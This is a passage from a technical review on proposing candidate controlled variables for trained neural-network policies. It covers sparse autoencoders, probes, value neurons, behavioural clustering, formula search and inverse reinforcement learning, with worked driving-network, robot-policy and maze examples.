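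Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the individual units that carry such a signal. They trained a small probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then removed the probe's least important inputs. The probe kept its accuracy with fewer than 1% of its inputs, which they call value neurons.

They next set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. It was 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random units, and 65.8% when they chose the units by Wanda, an established measure of importance. In the layer where they compared tasks, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

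This looks like evidence that the model uses its value signal, but the researchers call it preliminary. The chosen units overlap with those that have unusually large activations, so removing them might damage reasoning regardless of what they represent. The signal before the answer begins is also modest. The researchers measured how often a question the model gets right receives a higher prediction than one it gets wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. Value neurons averaged 0.67, and question length alone scored 0.62. On the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks.

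In the same study, Xu and colleagues stopped the model after each paragraph of reasoning, had it complete the answer many times, and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. A drop in value meant that the paragraph had made a correct answer less likely. They trained a second probe on changes in value larger than 0.3 and used it to choose among four possible next paragraphs. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. The investigator could likewise find the edits after which the coding agent's chance of passing the grader's tests falls, and list what each edit changed.

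The policy may not act on a value estimated from rewards. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead describes fitting a linear value function to the agent's activations so that the actions the agent chose lead to higher-valued states. This ties the value to behaviour, but because the function is fitted to reproduce the agent's choices, it can't be independent evidence of why the agent made them.

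### Before a value candidate deserves a test

A quantity that affects the value may be one that the network can't change. A faster lead car raises the value for the driving network, and an easier question raises it for a language model, but neither can be a controlled variable for that network. The investigator should also check that the candidate still affects the value when separated from whatever accompanied it in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the wall.

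She can then check the policy without running the simulator by changing the candidate in the readings, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the chosen action shifts to counteract the change. At 10 m/s behind a car at the same speed, the driving network above would accelerate at 2.5 m/s² with a gap of 25 m and brake at 2.5 m/s² with a gap of 15 m. At 12.5 m/s behind an equally fast car, it would neither accelerate nor brake with a gap of 25 m. The action therefore changes sign along $g = 2v$, close to the ridge in the value. If the action had not depended on the gap, just as the CoinRun policy's actions largely did not depend on the coin, the investigator could move the candidate to the bottom of her list, even if the value depended strongly on it.

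## Candidates from internal features and probes

The value head outputs one number for each situation, while the policy computes many intermediate quantities before choosing an action. Some of these may be quantities we wouldn't think of from looking at the reward formula or a map of the value.

Researchers mainly use two tools to read these numbers, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to recover a chosen quantity, such as the gap to the car ahead, from the activations. Because the researcher has to choose the quantity first, a probe can check a list of candidates but can't add to it. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features without needing a list, and the researcher then works out what each feature corresponds to. This makes it the better source of new candidates, although researchers seem to have used it only to explain,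 steer and monitor networks, not to find candidates for the test.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a network rarely has a meaning that a person could name. Networks seem to represent more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit carries parts of several quantities. A sparse autoencoder tries to give each quantity a direction of its own. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe the standard design, which (slightly simplified) works like this:

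$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = b' + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,u_i$$

The encoder takes a vector $x$ of activations and turns it into $m$ numbers, usually several times as many as $x$ has. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. Each number $f_i$ gives the strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction $u_i$ of length 1. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the features that are on, plus a constant $b'$. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

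$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns a dictionary from which only a few features are active at a time. Training does not specify what the features should mean.

The penalty shrinks every feature and removes faint ones. Suppose the activations contain a strength $y$ of one direction, at right angles to everything else that is active. Minimising $(y - f)^2 + \lambda f$ over the feature's value $f$ gives $f = y - \lambda/2$, or zero if $y$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 3 appears as 2.5, and a strength of 0.4 doesn't appear at all. A well-controlled error may be just as faint, which is another reason to record runs with pushes and wrong starts. Many newer autoencoders instead cap the number of features that can be on at once,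 but this also favours strong features over faint ones.

One possible remedy is to train the autoencoder to keep the information that determines the network's actions. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term to the loss, the error in predicting the network's score for each possible action from a linear function of the features. A quantity that is weakly represented but strongly affects the action is then more likely to get a feature.

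An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations accurately and still lose information the network needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained autoencoders on OpenVLA, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and moves a robot arm. In the last layer, the reconstruction captured 99.5% of the variance, but replacing the real activations with it cut the robot's success rate from 68% to 35%. In three earlier layers, the same replacement cut the success rate almost to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 numbered steps, and Jin and colleagues think small reconstruction errors change that choice and then build up. A second robot policy, π0.5, performed almost as well with the reconstructions as with its real activations.

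### From a feature to a candidate

An investigator can generate candidates from activations in five steps. The first four resemble published work on robot policies, and the fifth is an inference from control theory.

1. Record the policy's activations over many runs, including runs with pushes, along with the simulator's state.
2. Train several sparse autoencoders on them, each from different random starting values.
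3. Keep the features whose activity changes around events in the behaviour.
4. Find the quantity in the world that each of these features follows, and check the match on held-back runs.
5. Write that quantity down as a candidate with a formula, a reference, a time scale and a disturbance.

It is easy to mistake a represented variable for a controlled one, because a feature shows only that the network represents something. The network may represent many facts about the world without keeping any of them steady.

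It could also be an action that the network is about to take. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. In some of the network's internal maps of the board, strong activity at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed in a certain direction. An observer could easily mistake these squares for destinations.

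The most useful kind of feature to find would be one that represents an error, such as "too close for this speed", because an error combines the controlled variable and its reference. The reference by itself is much harder to find this way. If the driving network always aims for a 2-second gap, any activation representing that target would be constant, and the autoencoder would absorb it into the constant $b'$. The target might also exist only in the network's weights.

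Ahmed and colleagues fix a list of concepts in advance, separating states, such as "bowl grasped", from planned actions, such as "gripper closing next". Suppose a robot closes its gripper short of a bowl. If the feature for closing is on while the feature for being near the bowl is off, they conclude that the policy decided to close too early, rather than misjudging where the bowl was.

### Selecting features by events

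A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect one by one. Jin and colleagues chose a few by looking for changes at important moments in the robot's behaviour. They recorded 50 runs of each simulated task, such as placing a bowl on a plate.

The method found the important moments from the gripper's path alone. It picked the fewest points on the path such that straight lines between them stayed close to the real movement, which gave about four to seven points per run. It then grouped similar points from different runs of the same task, using the camera images, the gripper's position and state, and how far the run had progressed, and kept groups that occurred in at least half of the runs. For OpenVLA, this left 36 recurring events in one set of ten tasks.

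They scored every feature on how well its activity around each event matched a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. Features that stayed on at a constant level scored zero. Neither the path nor the groups depended on the autoencoder, so a feature couldn't score well just by helping to define the events.

Setting each of the top five features to zero throughout new runs tested whether the policy used them. In OpenVLA's last layer, this lowered success by an average of 19.2 percentage points. Zeroing the features with the highest average activity around events lowered it by 4.2 points, and zeroing those with the highest average activity over whole runs lowered it by 4.5. Zeroing random features made no real difference (+0.7). So for this policy, a change in activity at the right moment identified influential features much better than strong activity did.

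This advantage didn't carry over to π0.5. In the part that handles images and words, zeroing any single feature had little effect. In the part that produces the movements, all three scoring methods identified features whose removal lowered the policy's performance by 81 to 96 points. Event scores therefore don't reliably beat simpler ones.

The chosen features were also less specific than the events used to select them. When Jin and colleagues selected a feature from an event in one task and suppressed it, OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points in that task and by 17.3 in a different task. They suspect that many of these features take part in general skills such as reaching and grasping. A candidate such as "distance to the cream cheese" would be too narrow for a feature that does the same job for every object.

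In a measurement more relevant to control, they multiplied single features by 1.5 and recorded how high the robot lifted a bowl. Two features raised the lift by 6.1 and 7.2 cm without causing any failures, which suggests "height of the bowl while carrying it" as a candidate. One of the two came from the random sample, so event scores would have missed it. The result doesn't show that the policy controls the height, though. If the edit had only pushed the arm upwards, a policy that controlled height would have corrected it. Since the extra height remained, either the feature helps to set or sense the height, or the policy doesn't control height.

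To find controlled variables, the method needs different events. Jin and colleagues used moments when the gripper's motion changed, and they note that these miss changes such as an object slipping. A controlled variable rarely changes much in an ordinary run, so the investigator should use her own pushes as the events. The table covers two pushes to the driving network, with the same cruise-control settings as for the map of the value. The car starts out settled behind a lead car at 10 m/s.

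| Quantity | Lead car jumps 5 m ahead | Lead car speeds up to 15 m/s and stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Jumps from 2 to 2.5 s, then returns | Stays at 2 s |
| Gap | Jumps from 20 to 25 m, then returns | Rises to 30 m and stays |
| Own speed | Rises to about 11.3 m/s, then returns | Rises to 15 m/s and stays |
| Acceleration | Jumps to 2.5 m/s², then returns to 0 | Jumps to 2.5 m/s², then returns to 0 |

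She would look for features that pulse after at least one push and show no lasting step after any. A feature that follows the headway meets this condition. Features that follow the gap or the speed don't, because they show a lasting step in the right-hand column. A feature that follows the acceleration also meets the condition, but she can set it aside because acceleration is the network's own output.

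### Finding out what a feature follows

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active and describing what those moments have in common. The resulting name can overstate what the feature represents. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) recorded 500 OpenVLA runs, of which 51.6% succeeded, and looked for features that were associated with success or failure. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. Judged by eye, the feature seemed to be active when the robot was almost motionless near its target.

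Rogers and colleagues then used a model that takes video as input to describe what was happening when such features became active. They tested how well each description predicted whether the feature was active in new clips. Across 12 pairs of features and tasks, the descriptions scored 0.76 on average, where guessing would score 0.5. Descriptions shuffled between features scored 0.58. One description, about an open gripper approaching a pot, scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

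Features that correlate with failure could lead to useful candidates. A robot that stops near a pot might be failing to reduce some distance or to get a grip, and both distance and grip can be written as variables. But some of these features may only detect a difficult scene. The robot succeeded in 12% of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, so any feature that detected those pots would correlate with failure. This is less likely for feature 480, because its 29 failures came from four tasks.

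Ahmed and colleagues use a stricter naming rule. For each feature and concept, they compute precision, the share of the feature's active moments in which the concept is true, and recall, the share of the concept's true moments in which the feature is active. Both must reach a minimum, which is 0.9 for precision. They name the feature after the qualifying concept with the highest recall. The name must then meet the same minimums on runs not used to choose it, including runs on a task not used for the autoencoder or the naming.

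On OpenVLA, many names passed, while raw activations, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the network produced no names. Ahmed and colleagues present this as a reply to Swann and colleagues, who concluded that at most one in ten features in robot policies is general and that most respond to a narrow set of scenes. Ahmed's group attributes that finding partly to averaging all the activations of a camera frame into one vector before training.

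A name that is precise for each feature can still be misleading when several features share it. Tan and colleagues studied a small network that plays a game of sorting shapes into four buckets according to a hidden rule. For each bucket, they took the features that were at least 80% precise. At least one of these features was active whenever the network chose that bucket. But when at least one was active, the network chose that bucket only 51% of the time, averaged over the four buckets, because each feature added its own false alarms.

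Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the policy acts through the features they had named by holding one feature at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 features named after a direction of movement, this raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. On π0.5, the arm moved in the opposite direction along the named axis. Holding a feature named for +x movement at a high value cut the share of +x steps from 0.36 to 0.06. They attribute the reversal to how that policy encodes its decisions.

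These are strong results about actions, but an action is only the means of control. An investigator who knows that a feature moves the arm left would still have to find out what the movement keeps steady, by checking which quantities return to their earlier values after the arm moves.

### The maze network and its cheese channels

The best-known study of this kind for game-playing networks is Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It examines one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which was trained to move a mouse to cheese placed in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

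Mini and colleagues first tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. In 5,239 runs where it had to choose between the two routes, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes split predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. An investigator should therefore attach a condition to the candidate, such as "steps to the cheese, with a reference of 0, when the cheese is nearby". Averaging over all mazes could make control that depends on the situation look like weak control.

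"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" examines a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Visual inspection revealed 11 channels whose activity followed the location of the cheese. The paper did not use a sparse autoencoder to find them, since these channels were already readable.

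To check what the channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. So the channels mostly influenced behaviour through the location of the cheese, but they also carried other information.

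Then they set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5. This often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, but the control was only partial. The typical probability of each correct step on the way to a target square averaged 0.647 over all squares of 13 by 13 mazes, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. A mouse that takes each step correctly with a probability of 0.647 completes a ten-step path without error only about 1.3% of the time.

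Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must track the cheese through more than the 11 channels. Mini and colleagues also computed how adding cheese to a maze changed the activations. Subtracting this change made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect.

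They call the channels goal representations, but in a control loop the channels look more like a perception of where the cheese is. Subtracting the change often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which resembles the sensing check in the test. The edits show that the perceived location affects the route, so the distance to the cheese is worth listing as a candidate. A disturbance test would move the real cheese while the mouse was on its way and check whether the mouse changed course.

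### Probes for goals in Craftax

Probes are an obvious choice when the investigator already has goals in mind. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post, describes trying this on a network with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, another two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The researcher listed goals the network might be pursuing and trained a linear probe to read each one from the activations. The probes were highly accurate.

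But linear probes trained on the game's raw observations, without the network, did just as well. In Craftax, the player's surroundings and inventory often make the next step clear, so a probe can predict the likely goal even if the network doesn't represent it. Adding the probes' directions to the activations also didn't make the player pursue other goals. The post concludes that the network doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The evidence covers only goals that were on the list and that a linear probe could read.

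The same comparison would weaken the evidence from a probe on the driving network. The quantity "gap minus twice the speed" is a linear function of two raw readings, so a linear probe on those readings could already compute it perfectly. Even a perfectly accurate probe on the activations would add no evidence that the network uses that quantity.

The researcher next looked for goals in the weights. They trained the network further with a changed reward, such as one that counted only killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights. Then they copied the weights that had changed most into the original network. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained network on the new reward.

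The result is striking, but the post calls it inconclusive. The copied weights might contain an evaluation of actions against a goal, or they might only strengthen reflexes, such as attacking any cow in view. Each set of weights was also specific to one goal, and the researcher found no common place in the network where any goal could be inserted. The copied weights are also a problematic source of candidates, because extra training on cows creates or strengthens a tendency to kill cows. They show what the network can easily learn, which may differ from what it was keeping steady before that training.

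### How reliable the features are

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries when they start from different random initializations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a common way to compare two dictionaries, which is to pair their features one to one by the cosine similarity of their directions. A strict version counts a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match with a similarity above 0.7.

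Larger dictionaries tend to agree less with each other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8% of features had a match in a second dictionary when each held 512 features, but only 54.5% did when each held 32,768. Features also tend to be less stable when more can be on at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 on at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Jin and colleagues' short lists also disagreed, with at most two of the top five features matching between any two autoencoders.

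Several findings make it less worrying that some autoencoder features are unstable across training runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of what matters for reconstructing the activations and for the network's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and many respond to rare surface details. Groups of unstable features can also span the same low-dimensional subspace in each dictionary but divide it differently. *Neighbor Crowding* reports that a few statistics from one training run can predict fairly well which features are stable, so the investigator doesn't have to train many autoencoders to find them.

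Meaningful features seem to be more stable across dictionaries than the rest. Two of Ahmed and colleagues' dictionaries for OpenVLA shared 81 to 83% of their named features. Jin and colleagues' top features changed between autoencoders, but zeroing the top three in π0.5's movement part cut success by 67 to 89 points with each of three autoencoders. The investigator should therefore compare dictionaries by the quantities their features follow, and prioritize quantities that appear in most of the dictionaries.

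*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much training the dictionary contributes by comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the dictionary stayed at its random starting values. On one standard measure, how well a probe can recognise a concept from only five features, the partly random versions were just 3 to 8% worse. A version whose directions could move only slightly from their starting values matched and sometimes beat the ordinary ones in reconstruction.

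Ahmed and colleagues' results answer this only in part. Random directions produced no names on OpenVLA, but they didn't test a partly random dictionary with a trained encoder, the baseline that did so well. An investigator can run that comparison by generating candidates from both an ordinary and a partly random dictionary. If the two lists are equally likely to include a variable she already knows the network controls, the ordinary dictionary isn't worth the extra training.

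She can't settle the matter by choosing the dictionary with the best benchmark score either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from the most widely used suite. Scores on two of them could get worse as an autoencoder trained longer, and Chanin advises against using them. The most reliable measure was a version of the probing benchmark that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even this had trouble separating variants of the same design. Among four similar variants, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences clearly larger than training noise. These measures concern language models, so they would give her little information about a driving network in any case. A better measure for this purpose would be how often the features lead to a variable that later passes the test.

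### "Close" and "closing fast"

Even a reliable dictionary may not contain the controlled variable as a single feature. The sparsity penalty favours features that are off most of the time, but a headway has a value at every moment. The autoencoder may incur a lower penalty by encoding conditions that hold only occasionally.

Suppose the investigator trains an autoencoder on the driving network and finds three features that react to her pushes. She labels them "close", which is on when the gap is under 15 m; "closing fast", which is on when the car is at least 2 m/s faster than the lead car; and "fast", which is on at speeds above 15 m/s. All three labels are accurate, but none describes headway. For example, "close" is on at a gap of 14 m whether the car is going 5 m/s, where the headway is 2.8 seconds and too long, or 10 m/s, where it is 1.4 seconds and too short.

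If she turned each label directly into a candidate, she would get the wrong variables. "Gap, at least 15 m" fails when the lead car is doing 5 m/s, because the network settles at a 10 m gap and does not drop back. "Closing speed, at most 2 m/s" fails when the lead car jumps 10 m ahead, because the network speeds up until it is closing at 2.5 m/s.

She can do better by treating the quantities behind the labels as ingredients. The three features follow the gap, the closing speed and the car's own speed. Applying the same rules as in the earlier count of formulas to these three quantities, instead of all 20 in the log, gives

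$$(3 + 3 \times 4 + 1 \times 16) \times 5 = 155$$

candidates instead of 95,100. Gap divided by own speed is one of them.

A layer nearer the output might contain a feature for the error itself, which she could label too simply. If she looked only at runs behind a lead car travelling at 10 m/s, she might label it "gap under 20 m", repeating the mistake in her first candidate. Over a range of speeds, the gap at which the feature comes on would follow the line $g = 2v$, which gives the headway and its reference. The label "gap under 20 m" would fail on the runs she held back at one lead-car speed, unless that speed happened to be 10 m/s.

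The quality of the shorter list depends on the features used to build it. If the autoencoder had produced "close" and "closing fast" but not "fast", the same rules would have given 30 candidates from the gap and the closing speed, none of them time headway. The investigator should therefore test the formulas built from features first and keep the longer list in case they fail.

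## Candidates from behaviour: clustering, steady quantities and observers' guesses

An investigator who can't read a network's activations can still record what it does. She can sort the recordings into kinds of behaviour, such as closing up on the lead car, and then look within each kind for a quantity that the network brings back to the same value in every example. Researchers have published many sorting methods, but sorting alone doesn't produce a candidate.

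### Grouping similar stretches of behaviour

Behavioural clustering groups stretches of behaviour by similarity, without naming the groups in advance. For the driving network, it would go like this:

1. Cut each run into segments, either at fixed intervals or wherever the car starts or stops accelerating.
2. Describe each segment by a few numbers, such as its length, its average acceleration and the change in the gap.
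3. Choose a distance, which is a rule for how different two segments are. A simple rule rescales each number to the same spread and adds up the squared differences.
4. Run a clustering program, which puts segments that are close together into the same group.
5. Change the settings, run the program again, and keep the clusters that survive.

The description in step 2 can hide the controlled variable. Suppose the investigator records the network after it has settled behind lead cars travelling at 10, 15, 20 and 25 m/s. If her description includes the gap and the speed, the segments fall into four clusters, one for each lead-car speed. The gap doesn't vary within a cluster, so she can't tell from any one cluster that the network isn't controlling it. If she instead describes each segment by how much the gap and speed change during it, all the segments fall into one cluster, in which the gap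 ranges from 20 to 50 m.

The settings in step 5 can matter just as much. *Learning from the Test* (2026) uses a program to search for starting situations from which a trained network does worse than it could, then clusters the runs that began in them. It measures the distance between runs by dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to align two runs as closely as possible, so the runs can differ in length. The clustering program repeatedly merges the two closest runs or groups until only one group remains. The paper then takes the clusters at three cut-offs, set at 10%, 20% and 30% of the largest merge distance.

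| Task | Runs | Clusters at 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (drive out of a valley) | 3,752 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 106 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,739 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 1,543 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

MountainCar has three or four kinds of behaviour at every cut-off. On CartPole, nearly every run is its own cluster at a 10% cut-off, and fewer than four clusters remain at 30%, so the number of clusters there mostly reflects the cut-off. These figures are averages over five repeats. The investigator should also vary how segments are described and how the distance between them is measured, and check what share of the segments that were clustered together stay together.

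*'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) repeated an earlier clustering study and found the same three behaviours in a small grid world: reaching the goal in the top right corner, travelling to it from the middle of the grid, and falling into lava. But its clusters differed from the original ones in Seaquest, a submarine game, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

The same runs may also have several correct clusterings. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the task as sorting runs by the policy that produced them, and two runs conflict if no single fixed policy could have produced both. Suppose a car brakes in run A and accelerates in run B in the same situation, and never meets that situation in run C. A and B must go into different clusters, but C fits equally well with either, so even a perfect program would have to place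 it arbitrarily. This could happen with a network that has two modes, such as one for wet roads and one for dry, if some runs never show which mode it is in.

The names people give to clusters only sometimes suggest initial candidates. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that groups moments by how often one follows another and how close together they are. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid games, the method separated crossing lava, exploring near the wall and approaching the goal. "Approaching the goal" suggests the distance to the goal, with a reference of 0, but "exploring near the wall" doesn't suggest any particular quantity.

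For a language-model agent, the segments can be single steps. *Divergent Paths* (2026) turns each action and its result into a list of numbers, then clusters these separately for each task. It uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of at least five steps and does not need the number of groups to be set in advance. A run then becomes a path from cluster to cluster. On one medical task, the researchers removed the last step of each run before clustering because it revealed the answer that the grader scored. Similarly, if an investigator studying a coding agent includes the final test report in her segments, she may get one cluster of successful runs and another of failed ones, and learn little about what the agent was doing in either.

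### Which quantity ends at the same value

Suppose an investigator has used clustering to find a group of segments in which the driving network closes up on the lead car. The segments start from different situations, and she wants to know what they have in common at the end. She picks four runs in which the car began 60 m behind the lead car, at the lead car's speed, and settled within a minute.

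| Lead car's speed | Gap at the start | Headway at the start | Gap when settled | Headway when settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 60 m | 6.0 s | 20 m | 2 s |
| 15 m/s | 60 m | 4.0 s | 30 m | 2 s |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 3.0 s | 40 m | 2 s |
| 25 m/s | 60 m | 2.4 s | 50 m | 2 s |
| Spread, as a share of the mean | 0% | 35% | 32% | 0% |

The spread is the standard deviation. All four runs started with the same gap and different headways, and ended with different gaps and the same headway. She would expect this pattern if the network controls headway, and it rules out a fixed gap. The run at 25 m/s also settled outside the gap range she took from the reward formula.

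The closing speed also ended at 0 in every run. It had to, because the gap can't stop changing until the two cars have the same speed. But the closing speed was already 0 at the start, and the network moved it away from 0 to get closer. A network that controlled only its closing speed would have stayed 60 m behind. So she should look for quantities that converge from different starting values, and be suspicious of any that the network disturbs on the way.

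The same comparison works for the coding agent. She could break functions that one, three and seven tests depend on, let the agent finish each time, and check whether the number of failing tests, the number of passing tests or both always end at the same value.

### Searching formulas with a program

The investigator noticed headway because she had already thought of dividing the gap by the speed. A program could instead score every formula on her long list, but the score must be chosen carefully. Spread as a share of the mean is undefined for "gap minus twice the speed", whose mean is zero. It also makes useless formulas look good. The gap plus 1,000 m has a spread of only 1%, because adding a constant raises the mean without changing the standard deviation.

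A better score compares the real data with shuffled data. The program pairs every settled gap from the four runs with every settled speed, which gives 16 pairs, most of which never occurred. It then divides the formula's variance over the real pairs by its variance over all 16.

| Formula | Variance, real pairs | Variance, shuffled pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 125 | 125 | 1 |
| Gap + 1,000 m | 125 | 125 | 1 |
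| Gap − speed | 31.25 | 156.25 | 0.2 |
| Gap − 2 × speed | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Gap ÷ speed | 0 | 1.21 | 0 |

Shuffling can't change how much a single quantity varies, so the gap scores 1. The headway scores 0 because it is always 2 seconds in the real pairs but ranges from 0.8 to 5 seconds in the shuffled ones. A low score means that changes in the quantities offset one another, as they do when a system adjusts one quantity to make up for changes in another.

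Several formulas will tie for the best score. Besides the two in the table, the gap divided by the lead car's speed and the difference between the two speeds also score 0, since both cars have the same speed once the network has settled. Settled data can't distinguish these formulas, so the investigator puts them all on the list.

*Identifying dynamic regulation with machine learning using adversarial surrogates* (Teichner, Brenner and Meir, 2025) describes two programs that learn the formula instead of picking it from a list. The formula is a small neural network that turns all the measured quantities into one number. The older program looks for a number that stays near a fixed value. The newer one allows the value to drift, like the reference in Runkel's variation in which the Controller moves the knot in a circle. It trains a second network to predict the formula's next output from the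 previous ones, and looks for a formula whose output is easy to predict in the real data but hard to predict when the program replaces the latest measurement with one drawn at random.

Minimising a score like this can still go wrong, because shuffling produces physically impossible combinations. In Teichner and colleagues' example, a heart rate can change only so much in a second. A formula that gives 0 for every possible pair of readings and a large number for the impossible ones would score perfectly without describing anything the body regulates. Their method therefore alternates between improving the formula and reweighting the shuffled data until the current formula gives the same distribution of results on shuffled and real data. The reweighting removes the advantage the formula has just gained. The method stops when it can't improve the formula further.

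They tested the newer program on two simulations where they knew the right answer. In one, a feedback loop held the sum of two proteins near a value that rose and fell like a daily rhythm. The newer program's output correlated at 0.99 with the true sum, compared with 0.21 for the older program. In the other, bacteria divided on reaching a certain size, which drifted over time. The program received only each cell's size at birth, growth rate and time to division, so it had to work out the size at division from these. Its output correlated at 0.97 with size at division, 0.74 with size added since birth and 0.1 with time elapsed. Added size and elapsed time are the two rival explanations that biologists consider.

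These are good results, but the systems were small and each had a controlled variable for the program to find. Teichner and colleagues warn that accidental correlations can produce false results, and that a combination may stay steady because of how the parts of a system interact, without anything controlling it. The output is also a neural network rather than a formula. To turn it into a candidate, the investigator would have to vary one input at a time or run another program that fits a formula to the network. The newer program can't detect a variable with a fixed reference, so she would need to run the older one too.

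### A foraging network studied like an animal

The driving network has one behaviour and few readings. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a network with a much richer life, using methods from research on animals. It lived in ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid, of which it saw only a 9 by 11 window. The network had a memory but no explicit model for simulating what would happen next. Its reward at each step was

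$$R = 0.1\,\big(1 + \mathrm{sign}(h-5) + \mathrm{sign}(f-5) + \mathrm{sign}(d-5) + \mathrm{sign}(e-5)\big)$$

where $h$, $f$, $d$ and $e$ are its levels of health, food, drink and energy, and the sign is +1 above 5 and −1 below. This gives four candidates, each with a reference of "above 5". (Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four levels are above the threshold. By the formula, it is still 0.3 when one is below and 0.1 when two are, so the investigator should work from the formula.)

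The network first explored in widening loops around its starting point, then returned directly to places it had already found. The researchers fitted a regression to predict which patch of food it would return to, treating each choice as made 50 steps before the meal. The network preferred patches it had visited more recently and those where it had seen more cows, eaten less often and made larger errors in estimating its own position. It avoided patches where it had met more predators. Being near water made no difference.

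Two candidates that don't appear in the reward formula are "predators met per 100 steps, near 0" and "error in its own estimated position, near 0". The second probably arises because the researchers trained the network to report its position as well as to earn reward. But the regression shows only what influences a choice. It doesn't identify a reference or show that the network corrects anything. To test for correction, an investigator could move the network several squares and see whether it heads for a familiar place. The network did sometimes return to its starting point, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues think may have helped it reorient itself.

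The list would also have depended on when she looked. Early in training, the network stayed near its starting point for long periods, so "distance from the start, near 0" would have been a natural proposal. After about 20,000 rounds, it abruptly began to travel much further.

### Working back from behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. In a simple version, the investigator writes the reward as a weighted sum of quantities she has chosen. A program guesses the weights, works out how a network that maximised that reward would behave, compares this with the recordings, and adjusts the weights until the two match. Quantities with large weights become candidates.

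The trouble is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A car that stays at a headway of 2 seconds earns the maximum under each of these:

$$R_1 = -(g - 2v)^2, \qquad R_2 = -\left(\frac{g}{v} - 2\right)^2, \qquad R_3 = 0$$

$R_3$ rewards nothing, so all behaviours score equally under it and it is consistent with any possible recording. Multiplying a reward by 10 doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and neither does adding a shaping term of the kind Ng and colleagues analysed. We can also fit any network perfectly with a reward that gives 1 for whatever action the network takes in each situation and 0 for any other action, but this doesn't show what the network keeps steady.

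More recordings help with only some of these. A reward based on the lead car's speed, $-(g - 2u)^2$, also matches the settled runs, but runs in which the lead car changes speed would be evidence against it. No recording can rule out $R_3$. Methods therefore need a further assumption, such as a preference for simple rewards, and the answer depends partly on that assumption.

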